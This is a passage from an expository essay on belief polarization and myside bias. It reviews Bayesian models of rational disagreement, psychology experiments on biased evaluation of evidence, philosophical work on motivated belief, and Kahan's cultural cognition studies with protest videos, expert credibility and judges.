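Distrust of opponents can have a similar effect within a community. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated scientists who share all their results but give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own. Although everyone wants the truth and one answer is better, the community can split into stable camps, and that usually makes its beliefs less accurate. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on both sides want to help patients and read the same articles, but regard each other as quacks or servants of industry. They call the rule of thumb justifiable but don't claim that it is rational for the individual. In the first example, Ruth had some reason to trust the researchers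 less after one surprising result, but ignoring everyone who disagrees with her would go well beyond that.

### Checking hostile evidence more closely

Careful reasoners may also differ in which studies they examine most closely. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), considers people who look harder for mistakes in studies that contradict their views. This can be reasonable, because time is limited and surprising results are more likely to contain mistakes. Scientists also spend longer on anomalies than on results they expected. The flaws and alternative explanations that readers find this way are real, and they add to those readers' evidence. Two people who scrutinize different studies can therefore end up with different evidence, and may reasonably disagree more than they did before.

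Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, gives a mathematical version of a similar idea. Two people must bet on whether A or B is true, and win 1 if they are right. The first thinks A is 70 percent likely, and the second thinks it is 30 percent likely. They get one clue for free, which is right 60 percent of the time, and can pay 0.1 to examine another, which is right 80 percent of the time. The free clue points to A, which raises their estimates to 78 and 39 percent. The first person stops there because the second clue is worth only 0.02 to her. Even if it pointed to B, she would think A and B almost equally likely. The second person values the clue at 0.19, so he pays, finds that it points to B, and lowers his estimate to 14 percent. Both had the same evidence available and decided sensibly how much of it to examine, but their beliefs moved in opposite directions.

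The main difficulty for Kelly's argument is that people usually know, or could know, which studies they have checked. The argument justifies scrutinizing unwelcome studies more closely, but people should then allow for not having checked the others as closely. Suppose that 80 percent of the studies on some subject have a flaw that makes them no better than a coin flip, and that a sound study has a likelihood ratio of 3. Owen finds such a flaw in a study he dislikes and rightly disregards the study. He hasn't looked for a flaw in the study he likes, but it probably has one too, so he should give it a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Giving it 3 would ignore how common the flaw is. He should also give the full 3 to any unwelcome study that survives his checks, so a fair-minded sceptic will sometimes have to change his mind a good deal.

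Vaccari's model has another limit when applied to politics. The people in it check evidence because they gain something by being right. A voter gains almost nothing by being right about the death penalty, so by the same reasoning she should examine neither study. If she spends an evening looking for flaws in the one she dislikes, she probably does it for some other benefit.

### Changes of mind that people can see coming

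In these models, a person who follows Bayes' rule in the usual way can never expect a piece of evidence to move their opinion in a particular direction. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), regards this as a serious defect. Before Ruth reads the first death penalty study, she thinks there is a 66 percent chance that it will find a deterrent effect and raise her confidence to 95 percent, and a 34 percent chance that it will not and lower her confidence to 79 percent. The probability-weighted average is 90 percent, which is her current confidence. If she expected the study to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident before reading it.

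Real people can often predict which way their opinions will move. Dorst describes going to a liberal university in a liberal city while an old friend started tending bar in a rural town. Either could have guessed what the other would think about guns five years later. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard and had no view on a technical distinction that most students at Oxford accepted and most at Harvard rejected. He could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was not evidence for or against the distinction.

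Dorst thinks such changes can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how to respond to it. He illustrates this with a word puzzle in which you see a few letters with gaps between them and have to say whether any English word fits. If you find one, you can be certain. If you don't, there may be no such word, or you may have missed it. You can't tell how much your failure should count, so you stay near 50 percent confident that a word fits.

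Suppose that half of these puzzles have a solution and that you find half of those solutions. Out of 100 puzzles, you solve 25. Someone who knew these rates would lower their confidence that each of the other 75 has a solution to 33 percent, and their average confidence across all 100 would stay at 50 percent. But if you are unsure of your skill and only go down to 45 percent, your average drifts up to 59 percent. Dorst proves that updates of this general kind can each be expected to make a person more accurate, even when a long series of them predictably moves the person to one side. In politics, a person's existing beliefs may make it easier to recognise flaws in the arguments against them. Finding a flaw is like finding the word in a puzzle, and a person who doesn't find one is still left suspecting that it is there.

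A critic can reply that someone who knows about the drift can correct for it. After a few dozen puzzles, you could notice that your confidence has risen and start taking your failures more seriously. Each step may be better than not looking at the puzzle at all, but that is a low standard. Other theorists treat the drift itself as the sign of a mistake. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), for example, defines biases as systematic departures from the rule that expected future belief equals present belief. So to some extent, the two sides mean different things by "rational".

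Dorst also argues that people need a rational account of predictable beliefs because their own are so predictable. Without one, they must either admit that their convictions are irrational or claim to be an exception. That is a good reason to hope such an account is true, but it isn't evidence that the bartender and the professor formed their opinions in the way it describes.

### Is confirmation bias adaptive?

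Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, make the bolder claim that choosing sources that lean towards what one already believes can reduce error. Most of their argument concerns this choice of sources, such as which newspaper to read about energy prices. Using a form of probability theory borrowed from quantum physics, they calculate which source gives a person the lowest chance of picking the wrong one of two hypotheses. Someone who is undecided should choose a neutral source. As one hypothesis becomes more probable, the best source leans further towards it. A person who always chooses this way needs to remember only the latest result, and the chance of error falls exponentially as results accumulate.

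This result is interesting, but the choice is idealized and the comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. The alternative in their calculation is a single fixed source that gives a positive answer 47 percent of the time under one hypothesis and 58 percent under the other, so it barely distinguishes them. Even that source would reduce errors exponentially in the long run, though more slowly. Brody and colleagues also assume that no source is trying to deceive anyone, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in social matters. It may clearly fail for a partisan newspaper, for example.

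In a supplement, Brody and colleagues discuss how people interpret evidence, including in the Stanford experiment. They imagine a scale with five possible values, where one person is 96 percent sure of the second value and another is 96 percent sure of the fourth. The truth is the third. As noisy evidence comes in, the two people's beliefs can grow further apart for some time before they converge. Brody and colleagues conclude that the bias Lord and colleagues reported is consistent with Bayesian updating "and hence cannot be viewed as irrational".

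The example doesn't reproduce what the Stanford students reported. Brody and colleagues measure separation by an angle that depends on how much two sets of beliefs overlap, and the overlap can shrink without either person shifting belief from the other side to their own. For instance, if the evidence rules out the first and fifth values, the two people lose possibilities they had shared, and the angle grows. Since there is only one scale and both agree on what the evidence means, Baliga and colleagues' theorem implies that they cannot polarize in the sense of one moving up the scale and the other down.

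The word "hence" would be a mistake even if the example worked. If there is a rational route to a belief, holding the belief doesn't prove that someone is irrational, but they may still have reached it irrationally. Similarly, a correct answer in algebra doesn't show whether a pupil understood the problem or copied from a neighbour. Brody and colleagues come close to conceding this when they add that not every observed bias will have a rational explanation. Jern and colleagues are more careful throughout, and say only that nobody can rule out their explanations on the existing data.

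### Whether people actually reason this way

To test whether people polarize for the reasons in the models, researchers need to know what people believed beforehand. Jern and colleagues controlled these beliefs by giving 417 people an online medical problem. A patient had one of four diseases, divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Two test results then pointed to diseases in different classes. In one condition, the charts and results should lead a careful reasoner to dismiss the test pointing to the rarer disease and become more confident in the class that had seemed likelier at the start. People whose charts favoured opposite classes should therefore disagree more after seeing the test results.

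When Jern and colleagues also reminded people that both tests could not be right, 43 percent in this condition became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control condition where the tests named only the class of disease. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain. People were thus more likely to become more certain when they should have, although many did not.

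In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and measured how far their beliefs moved. An ideal reasoner who began at 65 percent confidence would have risen to 83 percent. In the experiment, 45 percent of people became more certain, compared with 31 percent in the control condition, but the average rise in confidence was barely larger. The results best fit a model of someone who can keep only two possibilities in mind at a time.

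In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues told half of the participants that one of the two answers would raise their taxes by 5 percent. This had no clear effect on how they revised their beliefs, and adding motivated reasoning to the model made it fit worse. But the tax was imaginary and a weak substitute for the loyalties involved in gun control. More importantly, people polarized too little when the evidence called for polarization. If this is generally true, a rational model that assumes everyone makes such inferences in full will tend to overestimate how much polarization outside the laboratory comes from them.

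A rational model can also explain too much, because the person who builds it chooses the background beliefs and, with enough freedom, can make almost any response look reasonable. In a 1975 experiment by Batson, Christians read a story about church leaders covering up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God, and strong believers became more certain of their faith. Jern and colleagues can reproduce this by supposing that the devout expect believers to face challenges. But they also have to suppose that people with a secular outlook think such challenges would have a probability of only 1 percent if Jesus *were* the son of God. Nobody had measured that belief, and it's hard to see why anyone would hold it. *Rational Irrationality* fits a similar model to experimental data on climate change. Fitting can suggest which beliefs might matter, but it can't show that the participants held them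 before the experiment.

The flexibility has limits, since no set of prior beliefs can justify a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Jern and colleagues' model of the Stanford experiment predicted that supporters who read the welcome study first would lose some confidence in deterrence after reading the unwelcome one, but the students reported becoming slightly more confident. Jern and colleagues say that the original report gave no measure of how much the answers varied, so the discrepancy may be due to chance.

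A rational explanation is therefore more convincing when researchers measure people's background beliefs in advance, or when it makes a new prediction, as Benoît and Dubra's does about unfamiliar evidence. Even then, it takes people's starting beliefs as given, and Stanovich argues that only beliefs based on evidence should count in this way. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by designing experiments in which different prior beliefs could not produce the result.

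## Tests of myside bias and the dispute over whether it is irrational

Stanovich came to this view of prior beliefs after years of measuring individual people's myside bias. He and fellow psychologist Richard West began comparing people's cognitive biases in the 1990s. They expected intelligent, open-minded people to show less myside bias than others, but on the whole such people did not. The implications of this finding depend on what the tests measure.

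### How psychologists measure the bias

The simplest tests ask people to list arguments. Toplak and Stanovich (2003) told students that a year at university really cost $12,000, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest. The students then listed as many arguments as they could for and against making students pay the full cost. The score is the number of arguments for a student's own position minus the number against it, so an opponent of full fees who writes four arguments against them and one in favour scores 3. Students tended to score above zero, according to the review *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*.

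A positive score is weak evidence of irrationality. People often hold an opinion because they know more arguments for it. Someone who knew four good arguments against full fees and only one in favour would be right to oppose the fees.

Other tests avoid part of this problem by giving everyone the same arguments. Stanovich and West asked students to grade other people's reasoning about abortion. Some of the arguments were one-sided and others were evenly balanced, but experts had judged them all about equally good. Myside bias was measured as the difference between students' grades for arguments on their own side and on the other, and it was large. Students also preferred one-sided arguments to balanced ones, even when the one-sided arguments opposed their view. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues instead asked people to criticise flawed experiments, and compared how well they did when they liked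 the conclusion and when they disliked it.

In a third method, which involves no arguments, people say how far they agree with a statement, such as one about the dangers of secondhand smoke, and researchers compare the answers of those with a stake in it and those without. If non-smokers gave an average answer of 5.0 on a six-point scale and smokers 4.2, the bias would be 0.8. Stanovich and West (2007) call this "natural" myside bias because participants aren't told to set their opinions aside. In this and related work, smokers were less likely to acknowledge the harm of secondhand smoke, and people who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. Religious people were more likely to think that religion makes people honest, and those who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer.

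These differences may not result from bias. Someone who already thought the invasion had made the country safer had a reason to vote for Bush, so the belief may have come before the allegiance. A religious person may also know more honest believers than an atheist does.

Stanovich and West removed such differences in a later experiment by randomly assigning American students to read one of two stories. Some read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. Others read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, which Germany was considering banning. The figures were the Explorer's real ones. In the first group, 78 percent favoured a ban, compared with 51 percent in the second.

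This is better evidence that people favor their own side, but the question was about policy. An American may care more about deaths on American roads, or feel less entitled to tell Germans what to ban. Both attitudes reflect values, and a person could hold either while reading the crash figures fairly. Also, only one of the stories named a familiar car model.

### Why intelligence offers little protection

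Stanovich and West tested whether intelligence reduces natural myside bias by checking whether the gap between groups such as smokers and non-smokers was narrower among students of higher cognitive ability. Across two experiments with 1,484 students and eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that it was. Counting later work, they examined 15 statements that produced a myside bias, and the bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of them. The more able students also showed just as much bias about the dangerous car.

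Tests that give each person a score lead to the same conclusion. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007), as summarised by The Wright Initiative, reported "near zero correlations" between cognitive ability and myside bias in two tasks. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other.) In Klaczynski's experiments, people with greater verbal ability criticised all the flawed studies better, but the gap between how well they criticised welcome and unwelcome studies was no smaller. In the 1980s, David Perkins found that more intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many they listed against their own view.

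Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, which makes any correlation look weaker. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because several of the correlations were zero.

They think intelligence helps only when people know they should set their opinions aside. In one reasoning test, participants read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The correct answer is yes. The instructions tell participants to suppose that the premises are true, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. Students who grade arguments about abortion get no such instruction, and the more intelligent ones apparently see no need to set their beliefs aside, though they are able to.

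In seven studies, Stanovich and West found that many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability (*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, 2008). These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways an estimate, and framing, in which a change of wording changes people's answers. Yet *The Bias that Divides Us*, Stanovich's Quillette essay about a 2021 book of the same title, lists both among the biases that intelligence predicts. The essay calls myside bias an "outlier" because more intelligent people are less prone to almost every other bias, which overstates the contrast. Whether intelligence predicts a bias may depend more on whether the test warns people about it than on which bias it is.

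If myside bias were mainly a matter of poor reasoning, people who reason well should show less of it. They don't, which counts against explaining the bias as a series of mistakes. But this doesn't establish that people are reasoning from their wishes, because two people with equally firm prior beliefs should be equally suspicious of a surprising study, however clever they are. Kahan makes the stronger claim that ability increases the bias, and relies on a different kind of experiment to support it.

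### Biased people and biased topics

Knowing how biased a person is about one subject also does little to help predict how biased they will be about another. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) describes the bias as highly dependent on content, which makes it unlike a trait such as shyness. If Owen watches Ruth dismiss a study of handguns, he learns little about how she thinks about university fees, and so has little reason to discount her opinions on them. Some topics, however, reliably produce more bias than others.

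Stanovich concludes that beliefs, rather than people, may differ in bias. He explains this with memetics, the theory that ideas spread by copying, much as genes do. A belief that discourages its holders from considering alternatives may survive longer and reach more people, whether or not it is true or helps them. This is speculative. A plainer explanation is that most people have strong feelings about a few subjects and a lot of evidence about a few, and these subjects differ from person to person. Either strong feelings or a lot of evidence would make someone resist contrary evidence on some topics and not others, so the finding doesn't help decide whether wishes or prior beliefs cause the bias.

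Crude measurement may also explain part of the result. A score based on counting half a dozen arguments depends heavily on which ones a person happened to think of. If chance accounted for 70 percent of the variation in scores on each of two topics, the two sets of scores would correlate at only 0.3, even if they measured a perfectly stable trait.

Still, nobody has found a group of generally biased people who could account for most disagreements. Someone who catches an opponent reasoning badly about gun control has no good reason to assume that the opponent reasons badly about everything, or that they themselves reason well.

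The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the bias is so widespread because human reasoning evolved mainly for use in conversation, where people have to justify themselves, persuade others and decide whether to be persuaded. A person making a case gains little by thinking up objections to it, since the listener will do that. So people put little effort into their own one-sided arguments and examine the arguments they hear more carefully. Two people who reason this way together divide up the work and may reach a better answer than either would alone. *Come Now, Let Us Reason Together* calls this the "interactionist" thesis, the view that individuals' biases contribute to successful reasoning in groups.

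The theory fits the listing task well. Students who write down arguments alone have nobody to argue the other side, and intelligence would help them build a case but wouldn't make them want to attack it. The theory fits the grading task less well, because people who are good at judging other people's arguments shouldn't give lower marks to equally good ones that oppose their own views. The division of labour also requires somebody who disagrees. If every member of a group supports gun control, they may all produce arguments for it without looking for the flaws.

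### Recent tests with headlines and eye-tracking glasses

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measured myside bias separately from simple ignorance. Some of its researchers had earlier worked on the Team Spain experiment. They showed 274 American Democrats and Republicans 80 news headlines, half of them true and half false, and asked whether each claim was true. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones favoured the Democrats, and the rest favoured the Republicans.

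A person can accept a false headline because they cannot tell true from false, because they believe most of what they read, or because it suits their side. To separate these, Hubeny and colleagues calculated how reluctant each person was to accept headlines of each kind:

reluctance = −½ × [z(share of true headlines accepted) + z(share of false headlines accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Suppose a Democrat accepts 60 percent of the true headlines that favour her party and 40 percent of the false ones. The two z values cancel out, so her reluctance is 0. If she accepts only 40 percent of the true headlines that favour Republicans and 20 percent of the false ones, her reluctance is 0.55. Her myside bias is the difference, 0.55, although she is about equally good at telling true from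 false in both cases. The average bias was 0.66 in this study and 0.90 in a second study, of 222 people for or against COVID-19 vaccines.

The results largely agree with the older ones. Hubeny and colleagues used a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on it were better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, with correlations of about 0.3 in both studies. But its correlation with myside bias was 0.11 for politics and −0.12 for vaccines, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. Correcting for unreliable measurement would change these figures only to about 0.14 and −0.16. Actively open-minded thinking, a questionnaire measure of willingness to consider contrary evidence, had similarly weak correlations with myside bias, 0.13 for politics and −0.12 for vaccines. The first shrank to 0.05 once the researchers took party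 into account.

None of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured reliably predicted myside bias on both topics. People with a stronger need to belong were slightly less biased in both studies, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.16, but neither correlation was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for party or attitude to vaccines. They had expected ten of the traits to predict the bias, some by strengthening people's motives and others by strengthening or weakening their prior beliefs. For example, they thought that people with low self-esteem might need to protect cherished beliefs, and that narcissists might be overconfident. Both sets of predictions failed, which is a problem for anyone who claims to know what causes the bias. However, the two studies used different participants, so they don't show whether somebody who is biased about politics is also biased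 about vaccines. Within politics, people's bias was fairly consistent from one headline to the next, so "topic" may have to mean something as broad as party politics.

A smaller study seems to contradict the older findings. Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, had 57 students at a Chinese college wear eye-tracking glasses while reading two passages side by side, one defending the safety of genetically modified food and one attacking it. Students spent 36 percent of their viewing time on the passage that agreed with them and 29 percent on the other. When they then listed arguments on both sides, they gave 189 for their own positions and 128 against. No student listed more arguments against their own position than for it. Students who spent relatively more time looking at one side also tended to list relatively more arguments for it, with a correlation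 of 0.78.

Students who knew more about genetically modified food were much less biased, with correlations of −0.72 for the lists and about −0.6 for gaze. Ban and colleagues did not measure general intelligence, so this doesn't directly contradict Stanovich. Knowing a subject might help people understand the opposing passage and remember its arguments, even if general intelligence doesn't. But political scientists who measured general political knowledge have found that more knowledgeable people are more biased.

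There are also reasons to distrust the size of these correlations. Only five of the knowledge test's ten questions usefully distinguished one student from another. With a test that unreliable, the correlation would normally be at most about 0.78, even if knowledge determined bias completely, and a result of 0.72 is suspiciously close to that. The students also appeared to return to the two passages 84 times in under two minutes, an average of less than a second and a half per visit, which is unusually short for reading. Finally, students with almost no opinion on the subject were as biased as those with stronger opinions, although wishes and prior beliefs should both have more influence on people who hold their views firmly.

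### When a prior belief should count

None of these tests shows that myside bias is a mistake. Stanovich accepts that both scientists and laypeople may use their existing beliefs to judge how credible new evidence is. In *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality*, Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that scientists gave better ratings to research reports that agreed with their beliefs, and argued that Bayes' rule might justify this.

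Stanovich's condition is that the prior belief must come from evidence. He borrows a distinction from the psychologist Robert Abelson between testable beliefs, which people hold because of what they have learned, and convictions, which they hold because of their values or loyalties. In the Quillette essay, he imagines a professor who knows of good evidence that intelligence is substantially heritable but wishes it were not heritable at all. The professor may reasonably doubt a new study of heritability if its result conflicts with the existing evidence. But a professor who doubts the study because it conflicts with the wish is projecting a conviction, which is the kind of myside bias Stanovich considers irrational.

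One way to set a conviction aside is to judge a study as if its conclusion were 50 percent likely. In the earlier example, Ruth was 90 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and her trust in an unwelcome study fell from 50 percent to 26 percent. If she had started from 50 percent instead, the two possible findings would have been equally likely whether or not the study was reliable, so her trust would have stayed at 50 percent. This would be the right correction if her belief were only a wish, but if the belief came from ten good studies, she would be ignoring that evidence.

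The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that many beliefs are mere wishes. In *Is Myside Bias Irrational?*, his 2021 review of Stanovich's book for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he called myside bias a "supposed" bias. Stanovich thinks that people get their convictions from inborn temperament and from parents, friends and schools, and seldom reason their way to them. Levy regards learning from other people as an ordinary way of acquiring evidence. In his view, almost everyone's beliefs, including many false ones, come from trusting some sources more than others, and that trust is usually reasonable. A woman who believes in gun control because everyone she respects does may be unable to name a single study, but their agreement is some evidence if she has found them sensible about other things.

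Stanovich and Levy then exchanged replies, each complaining that the other had misread him, though Stanovich later wrote that they agreed about many things. Levy has the stronger argument on one point, since a belief can come from social learning and still rest on evidence. But the woman's friends may all have got their opinion from the same newspaper, in which case the agreement of twenty friends is little better evidence than the opinion of one. She may also respect them partly because they agree with her. Stanovich's professor seems irrational on either view, because the professor knows the evidence but reasons from something else.

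Stanovich's rule is hard to apply to oneself because people seldom experience their convictions as wishes. He expects educated people to find it especially hard. People generally think others are more biased than they are, and he and his colleagues found that those with greater cognitive skills are more inclined to think so. He says these more skilled people are right about most biases but wrong about myside bias, and that their skill gives them false confidence that they reasoned their way to their politics.

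### Biases that people admit to

All this assumes that people would disapprove of their bias if they noticed it. Kunda made the same assumption when she wrote of an illusion of objectivity. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They count a belief as biased if it depends partly on considerations unrelated to its accuracy, such as whether holding it is respectful or loyal.

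They first asked 122 people, and then another 225, about propositions such as whether God exists, whether people have free will and whether everyone eventually gets what they deserve. Participants rated how much evidence they had, how morally good it was to hold each belief, and how confident and justified they felt. People felt more justified in believing what they considered morally good, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. This would not be expected if they thought that only evidence mattered.

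This result alone could mean that people have reasons they don't count as evidence. For example, someone may believe in free will because of how it feels to make a choice, but not think of that feeling when a survey mentions evidence. In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo therefore gave people a moral reason to favour a conclusion. Participants recognised that moral concerns had affected their judgment and still approved of how they had reasoned. The usual tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself disappeared. Participants also approved of demanding more evidence for a morally risky conclusion than for a safe one, as someone might before believing that a friend is a thief.

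Jettinghoff's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Believe What You Will*, extends this to other motives. Many participants approved of letting social and emotional goals influence their factual beliefs, though they approved of moral goals most. Those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved showed no sign of it. This suggests that the bias can operate even when people are aware of it. Yet even participants who said that beliefs should follow the evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive.

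Jettinghoff argues that this treatment of anecdotes also counts against the rational explanations, which mostly address why people doubt good evidence they dislike. The objection is only partly right, because people can rationally trust evidence more when it agrees with them. In the earlier example, Owen rightly raised his trust in a study from 50 percent to 62 because it agreed with him, and a friend's story might gain some credit in the same way. But whether a story can support a general claim at all shouldn't depend on its outcome.

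People who openly let morality influence their beliefs are not arguing in bad faith, and telling them they are biased may achieve little. Two people who disagree about whether a friend committed a theft may be disagreeing about whether friendship should affect what one believes, and more evidence about the theft won't resolve that disagreement.

### Whether a motivated belief can be justified

In *Skepticism Motivated*, the philosophers Carter and McKenna argue that a motivated belief may be unjustified even if it is true and its holder has excellent evidence for it. They use a standard distinction between having good reasons for a belief (propositional justification) and properly basing the belief on those reasons (doxastic justification). A juror who has heard compelling testimony but convicts the defendant out of racism has good reasons for the verdict but doesn't base it on them.

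Carter and McKenna's main example is Tim, a student who accepts whatever the people around him approve of. His family often discusses sound climate science, so he believes, correctly, that humans are warming the planet, and he can explain why. If he had grown up in a family that scorned climate science, he would have believed the opposite just as readily. They conclude that Tim has good reasons for his belief but is not justified in holding it, since he accepts those reasons only because the people around him approve of them.

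Carter and McKenna use the case of Rae to answer the objection that Tim, unlike the juror, does rely on the good reasons. Rae irrationally believes that only French mapmakers are reliable. She dismisses evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence from a Frenchman that afternoon. She too relies on good evidence, but her belief does not seem justified, because the author's nationality determined whether she accepted that evidence.

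Another objection, close to Levy's view, is that deferring to other people is usually sensible, and Tim may just be doing what everyone must. Carter and McKenna agree that he may defer to people he has reason to think are well informed, but they object to deferring to people because of shared values, which have no bearing on who is right about the climate. This seems correct, but it makes the verdict on Tim depend on details that the example leaves out. If he has noticed that his parents are usually right about factual matters, he is much less like Rae. It also does not matter much that he would have believed something else in another family, since the same is true of most people who learned history at school.

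Even careful people may have reason to worry. Carter and McKenna describe Diane, who grew up in a similar household but accepts the evidence on climate because it seems good to her. Then she reads the psychology of motivated reasoning and learns that people are poor judges of why they believe things. She can no longer rule out that she is like Tim. Carter and McKenna point out that this would make her belief unjustified on some theories of knowledge, though they don't insist that it does. How worried she should be depends on how common people like Tim are. Carter and McKenna think there are many, based largely on Kahan's experiments on cultural cognition.

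## Cultural cognition in the protest video and expert credibility experiments

Kahan's experiments grew out of a theory about why people fear different dangers. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that discredit behaviour they already dislike, so when they argue about risk, they are partly arguing about what sort of society to have. On this view, someone who thinks that industry creates unjust inequality will readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river, since that would be a reason to restrict the factory, while someone who admires industry will be slower to believe it.

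### Placing people on two scales

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions: how far people depend on each other or fend for themselves, and how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* traces the attempts to measure these dimensions with surveys. In the early 1990s, Wildavsky's doctoral student Karl Dake used opinion polls from San Francisco and Oakland to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Later researchers found that it wasn't unusual for the same person to score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory doesn't predict what such a person will think of the factory.

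Kahan and his collaborators place each person at a single point on each of two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. The full version asks people how far they agree with 30 statements, and a short version uses 12. For example, agreeing that the women's rights movement has gone too far counts towards hierarchy, and agreeing that wealth should be more equal counts towards egalitarianism. Suppose someone answering on a six-point scale gives a 6 to the statement that the government interferes too much in people's lives and a 2 to the statement that society must make sure everyone's basic needs are met. These answers add 6 and 5 to her individualism score, because the researchers score the second statement in reverse.

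Dividing each scale in the middle sorts people into four groups according to their two totals. Hierarchical individualists tend to favour traditional roles and free markets. Egalitarian communitarians tend to favour equality and shared responsibility, and the theory predicts that they will worry more about climate change. The other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, fit less easily into the usual categories of right and left.

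### One video and two protests

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked about 200 American adults to act as jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the protesters said they had only been making their case with passion. The jurors watched a video of the demonstration and decided whether the protesters had broken a law that, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, prohibits obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who are entering, leaving or lawfully staying in a building.

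The researchers told half the jurors that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were outside a college recruitment centre, objecting to the exclusion of openly gay people from the military. Finding footage that suited both stories was difficult, since the two kinds of protester tend to look different. *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, a post by Kahan's research group at Yale, the Cultural Cognition Project, explains that the researchers took their scenes from 90 minutes of footage of demonstrations in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2009, when large crowds turned out against visiting members of an anti-gay church. A trial on judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

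The table gives the percentage of each group who said that the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Group | Described as an abortion clinic | Described as a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |

All four groups saw more blocking when the protesters' cause conflicted with their values. Answers to other questions, such as whether the protesters screamed in people's faces, followed a similar pattern. The result resembles *They Saw a Game*, a 1950s experiment in which students from two colleges watched a film of a football game between their schools and disagreed about which of the referee's calls were correct.

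A single left-right scale would have hidden part of the pattern. Among viewers told that the protest was at a clinic, the large gap was between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians hardly differed, although they usually take opposite sides in American disputes about risk.

The percentages are rough, because dividing 200 people among eight cells leaves only about 25 in each. A 21-point shift in one group of that size could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all four groups shifting in the predicted direction, and the two largest shifts were more than 30 points.

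### One scientist with two opinions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman applied the same approach to scientific authority in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), with a sample of 1,500 American adults. Participants read about a scientist with a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an extract from the scientist's book on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The scientist described the risk as serious in one version of the extract and slight in the other. Participants then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on the subject.

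When the scientist described climate change as a serious risk, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians accepted the scientist as an expert, compared with 23 percent of hierarchical individualists. People were generally more likely to recognise the scientist's expertise when the opinion in the extract matched the common view in their own cultural group.

This complicates one of the innocent explanations of disagreement. Ruth and Owen may disagree about handguns because they trust different criminologists, and trusting a criminologist is usually reasonable for someone who can't check the evidence. But if they each decide which criminologists to trust by looking at their conclusions, their trust is partly a result of the disagreement, not an independent cause of it. Both could even sincerely believe that most experts agree with them.

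### Judges, lawyers and law students

The people in these experiments had no legal or scientific training. To find out whether training helps, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two invented legal cases to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public (*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, 2016).

In one case, participants had to decide whether leaving reusable water bottles in a desert wildlife preserve broke a law against depositing debris. In one version, an immigrant-aid group had left the bottles for people crossing the border illegally. In the other, the bottles belonged to construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. In the second case, a police officer deliberately released confidential information without realising that this was illegal, and participants had to decide whether the officer had "knowingly" broken the law. The information went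 either to a centre that advised women on where to get an abortion or to a religious centre that advised them on alternatives.

Whether the bottles are debris should not depend on who left them. Members of the public tended to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, and law students showed only modestly less bias. But the Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* reports that judges generally decided that the bottles were legal and that the officer had broken the law, whatever their values and whichever version they read. The lawyers answered much as the judges did.

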